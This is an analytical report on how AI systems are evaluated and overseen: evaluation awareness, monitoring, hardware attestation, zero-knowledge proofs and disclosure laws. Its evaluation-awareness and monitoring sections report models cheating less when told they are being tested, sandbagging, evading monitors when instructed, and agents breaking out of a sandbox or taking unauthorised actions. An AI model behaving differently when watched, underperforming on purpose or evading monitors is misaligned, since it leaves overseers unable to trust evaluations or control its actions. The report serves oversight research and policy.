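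Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use, using up to five questions chosen to bring out each model's ability. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

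These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. A model could also answer dishonestly, and nobody has tested whether this happens. The real conversations came mostly from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic.

Models' outputs also mention tests without prompting. Apollo found that 50.6% of Astra's samples at its highest reasoning setting expressed awareness of being evaluated. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model's outputs mentioned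 being tested so often.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changed little when reasoning models said they were being tested. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one recent model. When peralice added a single line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a reassuring result for one model applies to its successor.

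Anthropic's own figures also suggest that awareness can influence behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, the model underlying Fable 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the audit's results are less reliable but cannot correct for it.

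The UK institute found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercise was simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be fake, the test would exaggerate the danger rather than understate it. But such a model can still do harm if it mistakes a real target for a fake one. In real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

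### What developers do about evaluation awareness

OpenAI uses another model to read Astra's written reasoning and flag what OpenAI calls metagaming, reasoning about how Astra will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI separately counts cases in which Astra appears to act on that reasoning. This method cannot detect awareness of being graded or monitored that Astra never writes down, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain legible in written reasoning as training continues.

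A second response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the responses of the software tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A judge model that had to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

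Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This makes the comparison fairly convincing, at least for the kind of work OpenAI's employees do.

Developers can also intervene inside the model. Li and colleagues cite work by Anthropic and others in which suppressing the internal signals of test awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a related experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders cannot intervene in this way on a closed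 commercial model unless its developer lets them.

### Rost's six kinds of opacity

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the obstacles to overseeing AI systems change in kind as the systems become more capable. Disclosure can solve the problem of a company keeping a simple formula secret, but it works much less well for a system that responds to its own evaluation.

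| Kind of opacity | Source of the difficulty | Example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps a secret | The COMPAS risk score | Yes |
| Complexity | Officials have too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices in the US | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn values such as fairness into technical rules | The EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody has a reliable way to verify the claim | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not a model's abilities | No |
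| Adversarial | The system detects a test and adapts | Tests by the UK institute | No |
| Self-referential | A company writes, applies and interprets its own rules | Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | No |

Rost draws the main boundary between the last two kinds and the earlier ones. In the last two, the company or system being overseen can adapt to oversight or control it. The boundary is less clear than the argument requires, because Rost says disclosure does not resolve epistemic opacity either.

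The evidence comes from Rost's comparison of six arrangements: COMPAS in criminal sentencing, US regulation of AI medical devices, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspections, the UK institute and developers' voluntary commitments. Rost asked the same six questions of each, such as whether an outside body can halt the system and whether affected people can contest decisions, and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. Nuclear inspection served only as an analogy. Of the other five, voluntary commitments received six strained or failing ratings, the UK institute four, sentencing and the EU three each, and medical devices one.

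Rost acknowledges that one person both devised the framework and assigned all the ratings. The most capable systems in the sample are also subject to the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions. Medical devices are more sophisticated than COMPAS but have fewer problems, probably because their regulator can order recalls. Rost also concedes that, without the voluntary commitments, too few cases remain to support even a hypothesis that problems grow with capability.

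The distinction between secrecy and adaptation is still useful, but it need not depend on how capable a system is. Simple software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Self-referential opacity is also a different problem from a model that detects tests, because a legislature can reduce it by appointing an independent checker.

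### How far the gaps can narrow

*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) is more optimistic. It proposes that regulators rely less on explanations of how an AI system works and more on validation, meaning evidence that the system's outputs are reliable. Developers would have to provide this evidence before and after release, and independent bodies would check high-risk systems. This approach does not require anyone to understand a model's internal workings, but the paper leaves open how well validation can work for systems that keep changing.

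Repeated tests with new tasks reduce the sampling problem and can keep up with new versions, but they do little about evaluation awareness if the model recognises the new tests too. Internal access helps more with evaluation awareness, but outsiders get only what the company allows, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days but could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with an older model's instead. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal methods and configurations that outsiders cannot use, and that this is common across the industry.

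Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness alongside test results. Model reports should also give the number of trials, how the developer chose the tasks, and which version and safeguards it tested. Readers could then calculate the bound themselves. SB 53 requires large developers only to summarise their assessments and results.

Monitoring after release is the strongest reply to Rost, because it covers the version in use doing real tasks. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools. But monitors also fail. If a model failed 30,000 times in ten million uses, a monitor that caught 90% of the failures would still miss 3,000. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

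These methods cannot rule out rare catastrophes. No developer can run enough realistic trials to show that a disaster will not happen once in many millions of uses, and monitoring may detect the first one only after it has begun. Real incidents can also undermine an assessment that tests seemed to support. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". In its August 2026 risk report, the company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

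The other large gap is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that hides the ability may get the same score as one that lacks it. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, but has not shown that the model does so on its own. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

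## Attestation by hardware and cryptography

Customers usually have to trust a company's claim that it is running the same version of an AI system that it tested. Remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can provide better evidence. In remote attestation, a chip signs a message stating which software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an output came from a particular calculation without revealing the private data involved.

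Both depend on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one number among a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. A company can publish a model's hash without revealing the model. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

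### How a chip reports its software

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example wants to confirm that its supplier's server is running the ranking software that an auditor tested. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out standard terms for this kind of check, which typically works as follows:

1. As the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. Often each layer hashes the next before starting it, beginning with code that nobody can change.
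2. The hospital's checking program, called the verifier, sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with approved values.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the same checks for software that helps assess grant applications. Without the random number, the supplier could record a good answer, change the software and later replay the recording. The number proves that the chip signed after the hospital asked, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that it does not show when the chip took the measurement. Today's signature may cover a hash taken at last month's start-up, so the system must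 also prevent anyone from altering the program while it runs.

A trusted execution environment is protected hardware meant to isolate a program and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change what is inside.

### Running a safety test in protected hardware

Developers don't want to give auditors their model weights, and auditors don't want to give developers the test questions, because a developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in protected hardware that neither side can look into.

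The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The protected machine creates a new key pair and signs a statement containing the public key and the hash of its own software. After checking this statement, the developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the machine can decrypt them. The machine runs the test and releases a single overall score, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A public log stores this statement. People who later use the model through protected hardware can get a signed record showing that their answer came from the model that received that score.

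Such records could be useful in court. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove which model was driving. A rejected job applicant could use such a record to establish which version of the software ranked her. But if the supplier had deleted that version, it could not be reconstructed from the hash.

The researchers tested their protocol on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype used Amazon's protected hardware, so it had to run the model on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) normally used for AI. The table gives costs and speeds in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

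| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Unprotected, four cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Unprotected, eight cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| Unprotected GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

Protection reduced speed by only about 10% on four cores, but it more than doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. The paper's summary says the method costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. The paper's own prices give that ratio for the unprotected four-core machine and a ratio of about 48 for the protected one. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU.

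Newer chips remove most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off, using up to eight GPUs. Protection slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when they were answering prompts and by 10–13% during training, while poorly configured software slowed by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection withstands attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports similarly small slowdowns for answering prompts, at under 7% for a small Llama model and almost nothing for a larger one. Slowdown is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a protected test. This conclusion does not extend to protecting a whole frontier training run, because such runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance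 of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

The prototype also shows how a valid attestation can mislead. It stored the model's weights less precisely to fit them into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed statement that proves the first came from the second but not that the two behave alike. Auditors should insist on testing the version that people will use.

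### Proving the calculation itself

Unlike remote attestation, zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in the chip, but they take much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work for AI models. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then expresses the model's calculation as a set of equations and proves that it has values that satisfy all of them.

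Most of a model's work is multiplying and adding, so the company must often prove that a very long sum has a particular value. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm this without redoing the sum. For example, the company might claim that the four values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

1. The company adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
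2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, for which 5x + 3 gives 38.
3. The company sends the original formula with x fixed at 7, which is 10y + 14. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 14 + 24 = 38, as expected.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which 10y + 14 gives 54. It then confirms that f(7, 4) is also 54.

If the company had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false formula, such as 6x + 3, in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false and true formulas will almost certainly give different values at a random x. At x = 7, the false formula gives 45 and the true one gives 38. The company would then have to defend 45 with another false formula, and the last step would almost certainly reveal the false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms needs 30 rounds. Real systems choose their random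 numbers from a very large range, use the commitment for the final check and add steps that hide the private values. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the company proves that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. The figures below, which Xia and colleagues collected, come from different machines and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

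| Task | Model | Reported proving time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Process a prompt of 2,048 tokens once | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| Make one fine-tuning update | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Generate text | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 174 tokens per minute |
| Generate text | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second |

Proving a fine-tuning update takes about a thousand times as long as making it. Xia and colleagues also ran a public version of the software behind the 803-second figure on a different type of card, and their measurements implied about 25 minutes for a model with only 7 billion weights.

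The Gemma result, announced by the start-up Attestable in August 2026, is much faster than the rest. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the system handles up to 16,000 tokens and rounds some of the model's calculations to whole numbers. Attestable had not named its proof method, so a customer could not judge how hard it would be to fake a proof.

A faster approach is to commit to every intermediate result and check only some of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-weight model took 388 seconds, while committing to its calculation took 5.8 milliseconds. The company then reveals the values along one path through the network, which exposes some weights. A single check can also miss a change elsewhere, so the method suits repeated spot checks better than a dispute over one answer.

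Even a full proof covers only what the equations include. In the software that Xia and colleagues adapted, altering the weights alone did not make verification fail, because the code did not tie the proof to the weights' values. They also cite research showing that a company can choose weights that make a large model do no more useful work than a much smaller one, while still producing a valid proof. A customer who pays for a large model therefore also needs to test how well it performs.

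### Evidence before an agent acts

AI agents increasingly take actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing software to the public. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should need signed evidence from independent sources before each such action. The idea is modelled on medicine, where nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence.

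Under this proposal, an agent could write software freely but would have no password for releasing it. It would request permission from a central hub, which would issue a random identifier for that request and list the evidence it needed. The agent would then collect signed statements from separate services for testing, code review and security scanning. The hub would check the signatures, confirm that every statement carried the right identifier and had not expired, and apply a fixed rule. In the paper's example, the software must pass its tests, the tests must cover at least 80% of the code, and there must be two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious security flaws. If anything were missing, the hub would refuse the request. It would record each decision in a log that reveals any later changes to its entries.

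The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the services' private keys. This is much safer than asking an agent whether it ran the tests. But Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signed statement can still be false, and that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. Collecting the evidence also takes time, so the method suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

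The hub must also be the only way to perform the action. A hub that controlled only the official route would not have stopped the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox.

### Signed origins for images and sound

California's AI Transparency Act requires a kind of attestation for AI-made images, video and audio. SB 1000, which amended the act on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, extended it to companies of any size that make generative AI systems available to the public in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that each provider must embed a hidden disclosure in the content where technically feasible. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads it. SB 1000 removed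 their duty to offer users a visible label, so viewers may not learn that AI was involved unless they use the tool or a platform tells them.

Provenance data describe where content came from and how people have changed it. SB 1000 requires their format to be compatible with widely adopted standards but does not itself require a digital signature. The best-known standard, from an industry coalition called C2PA, uses one. Software hashes the image, adds a record of its origin and edits, and signs the result. If somebody later changes the image, it no longer matches the hash.

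People can also remove a signed record, for instance by taking a screenshot, so a missing record does not prove that a picture is authentic. The act therefore requires the hidden disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. This may be hard to achieve, since the bill's findings, quoted by TechInformed, describe the technology as "still developing". The act does not cover minor modifications, which include cropping, sharpening and removing background noise, according to the California Assembly analysis.

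A company that licenses its model to others must act within 72 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the disclosure. It does not have to look for violations, so a licensee who quietly removes the disclosure may go unnoticed.

Large online platforms must start detecting provenance data in January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from January 2028. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026) shows that the governor approved AB 2713, which changes the platforms' duty, on the same day as SB 1000. CalMatters summarises AB 2713 as covering data "associated with" content as well as data embedded in or attached to it, which could help when a record is stored separately from the image.

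A camera's signature identifies the device that took a photograph, but it does not prove that the scene was real. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-made picture, the camera can still produce a valid signature.

### The right program and the wrong test

Remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can establish which program ran on which input, but not that the program is safe or that anybody chose a suitable test. Even if protected hardware had certified every step of the New York bias audit that used random scores, the audit would not have measured bias.

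The hospital's supplier could likewise prove that a particular version of its software produced an impact ratio of 0.75 from a particular file, but the proof would not show that the file included every applicant. Protected hardware also would not prevent a model from recognising a safety test and behaving better than usual.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to judge whether the test was well chosen. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor shares the questions only with the regulator, and the public sees a score and some hashes. This prevents developers from training on the questions, but outside researchers cannot check whether the questions are too easy. The regulator would need enough expertise to find such faults without their help.

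Many legal duties also concern people rather than programs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes remotely attesting the information needed for legal compliance as an "open problem". A hash can identify a training dataset but not show that the developer obtained the data lawfully. A signed record can show that a recruiter clicked "approve", but not that she considered the application.

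### Who must still be trusted

The verifier relies on the chip maker to build hardware that measures software correctly and keeps its private key secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that these keys are fused into NVIDIA's H100 chips at manufacture. Anyone who obtained a signing key could produce false statements that passed every check. Services that supply evidence about an agent's actions have the same weakness, and a key leaked from one of them could authorise an action that should have failed.

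Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But this increases the risk that the secret weights and questions will leak, since breaking any one system would expose them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that manufacturers design protected hardware mainly to resist software attacks. Researchers have compromised such hardware through physical attacks, and noze reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises. This is a particular problem for regulators, because the company they want to check may own the machine. A protected test would be more convincing on a computer that the regulator or a neutral party kept physically secure.

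Whoever sets the approved value has at least as much power as the chip maker. If that value is the hash of an unsafe program, the verifier will accept the program. According to noze, Google's private AI service checks its machines against the company's own "internal reference values". NEAR AI (2026), which sells protected AI services, observes that in most deployments the operator both produces the attestation and checks it. NEAR AI now uses a checking service from Intel. That is an improvement, but Intel also makes protected processors, so customers still rely on a chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on hardware, but someone must still confirm that the published commitment belongs to the model the auditor tested.

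Public logs and software that outsiders can rebuild would make approved values easier to check. A regulator could also set the values. An auditor in Illinois, for example, could record the hash of the model it examined, and the state could require the company to prove through attestation that its servers were still running that model. The state would then have to decide which updates needed a new audit, because correcting a typo changes a program's hash just as completely as removing a safeguard.

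## Whether disclosure changes how systems are built

Disclosure alone does not stop a company from selling a poor product. But supporters of disclosure laws expect companies that must publish bad results to improve their systems, because customers, investors or officials will react. Economists have worked out when this pressure should arise, and decades of disclosure rules on food, pollution and professional advice provide evidence on whether it does.

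### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument for why companies would disclose voluntarily in 1981, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts. Suppose ten companies sell hiring software whose quality runs from 1 to 10. Each can prove its own quality at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the companies at 6 and above gain by publishing. Buyers then infer that a silent company has a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the companies at 4 and 5 publish too. The process continues until only the worst company is silent, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and if it always happened, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

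In 1985 Ronald Dye changed one assumption by supposing that some companies have no evidence about their quality and cannot prove that they have none. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never ran a test.

Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of companies without evidence. A company with evidence publishes only if its quality is above some cutoff, t. The silent companies then include a share p that has no evidence, with an average quality of ½, and a share (1 − p)t that is hiding a bad result, with an average quality of t/2. A company exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the average quality of all the silent companies must equal t:

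[p × ½ + (1 − p)t × t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t] = t

Multiplying this out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, which has one positive solution:

t = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If a quarter of companies have no evidence, the cutoff is 1/3. Half of all companies say nothing, and half of those are hiding a bad result. If only 1% have no evidence, the cutoff is about 0.09. One company in ten says nothing, and nine-tenths of those are hiding a bad result. The share with a genuine excuse falls by a factor of 25 but the cutoff falls by less than a factor of four, so even a few companies without evidence can make it possible for many others to hide bad results.

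For a legislator, this suggests that a duty to test may matter more than a duty to publish. If the law makes every supplier of hiring software run the same test, and buyers know this, p falls to zero and buyers can no longer attribute a supplier's silence to its not having run the test. Under a duty to publish without a duty to test, a company can avoid bad results by not testing. SB 53's rules on internal use have this weakness, as noted earlier.

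*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a company's choice of whether to gather evidence when certifying a result has a cost. If outsiders cannot see how much evidence the company gathers, and certifying is cheap enough, the company can certify results above a cutoff. If outsiders can see how much it gathers, the company never certifies anything, even when evidence is free, and it may gather none at all.

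*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that complete unravelling is possible only if the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value of the information a company could disclose. An AI developer's costs can easily exceed that value, because admitting to training on copyrighted books, for example, may attract a lawsuit.

Compulsory testing may not be enough to get results published. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to publish their hygiene grades. Inspectors had visited all of them, so none could claim to have no evidence. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones published less often than the weaker ones, perhaps to signal confidence. A legislature that wants test results made public should therefore require companies both to test and to publish.

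The theory also assumes that buyers recognize when a seller is silent and draw the right conclusion. A job applicant who never received a notice can't do that. Courts can sometimes draw the conclusion instead. Under a new European rule, for example, they presume that a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence from them.

### Restaurants, factories and paid advisers

For years, the best-known success of disclosure was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. The county began issuing letter grades in January 1998, and most of its large cities soon made restaurants display them. In a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie concluded that the grade cards caused restaurants to become cleaner. They found that inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. They estimated the fall in admissions by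 comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the 20% result, then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared. Illness was already falling when grading began, and it fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

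| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as though these had introduced grading in 1998, and estimated a similar drop in admissions.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found that foodborne illness fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a response to that reply, reports that adding two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect. The critics have the better case, because a regional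 outbreak explains why counties without grade cards also improved.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the 2003 study's findings about inspection scores and diners, so the cards may still have made kitchens cleaner. But much of the improvement in health probably came from changes on egg farms. Investigators traced the outbreak largely to eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and hazard controls like those in US meat plants. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and somebody cited its result on illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

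Pollution reporting is a more encouraging example. In 1986 the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies listed in the first data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it was published. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that the companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors read the data, so this effect didn't depend on many local residents reading it.

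Pollution may have fallen less than factories reported. They could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a factory could report a drop just by changing its estimation method. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which makes it hard to say how much of any real reduction came from publicity.

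Disclosure can also make behaviour worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar more closely, advised them. The experimenters paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high, and told only some of the guessers that their adviser was paid for high guesses.

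| Adviser's pay depended on | Did the guesser know? | Average value the adviser suggested |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt that warning the guessers made it acceptable. The participants were students playing for small sums with people they would not deal with again, so a doctor or a software company with a reputation to protect might behave better. Still, a developer that lists a model's flaws in a system card could reason in the same way and feel less need to fix them once it has warned its customers.

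### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such disappointments are normal. For a disclosure to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step often fails. People face far more disclosures than they could read, and many would rather not study the decision. Legislators keep adding disclosure requirements because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than a ban. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites US home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and have not curbed predatory lending.

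Ben-Shahar and Schneider once made an exception to their criticism of mandated disclosure for Los Angeles restaurant grades, which they praised for their simplicity. If Ho and colleagues are right, the case for that exception is weaker than it seemed.

Their objection applies best to disclosures for ordinary consumers. The toxics inventory did not depend on consumers, and Shen and colleagues recommend writing AI disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else. A company may also fix a problem before it has to publish anything. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that a duty to disclose conflicts of interest led more advisers to turn them down when they could, a choice the advisers in the coin experiment did not have.

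Even when a disclosure rule changes a product, the change may be for the worse. After US food makers had to start labelling sesame as an allergen, some added it to their recipes and declared it on the label, because that was easier than keeping every trace of it out of the factory. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. A rule on labelling trans fats, which took effect in 2006, worked much better. Many manufacturers changed their recipes, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that trans fats in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009, although some cities had also restricted trans fats in restaurants. In both cases, these manufacturers did what was cheaper for them, which was to declare sesame but replace trans fats.

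### AI companies after bad publicity

The clearest case of AI companies fixing a product after someone published its faults dates from 2018 and involves a kind of software that has since changed greatly. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent each company its results in December 2017 without naming the others, then published all the names in February 2018.

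Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the gap between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
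| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The improvements were probably real, because nobody had given the companies the test photographs, so they could not have trained on them. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This is consistent with publicity having caused the improvements but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017 and they may have been improving as well.

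The three companies faced unusually strong pressure. Outsiders had chosen the test, the results were easy to understand, and customers could switch to a competitor that did better. Gathering more varied photographs and retraining a model was also fairly cheap. The audit was not a disclosure by the companies. If a law had let each company choose its own test, all three might have reported good scores without fixing their systems.

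Comparable evidence for the disclosure laws does not yet exist. No published study seems to have compared how developers built their models before and after California's AB 2013 or SB 53 took effect. OpenAI paused some work on Astra under its own safety framework, and one employer told researchers that it avoided automated tools for jobs in New York City, but these examples don't show how most companies respond.

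Shen and colleagues give several reasons to expect little from AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. Customers who object to how developers collect data have few alternatives, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. A developer can also relabel a sensitive dataset and continue to use it. Breaking the law may also be cheaper than complying honestly. California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition statute, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas admitting to the use of copyrighted or personal data could lead to a much larger claim.

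The law may also direct attention to the wrong part of the system. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training by giving more weight to examples from groups that appear rarely. A balanced dataset is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. If the aim is fair results, requiring companies to test the results would serve that aim better than requiring them to describe the data.

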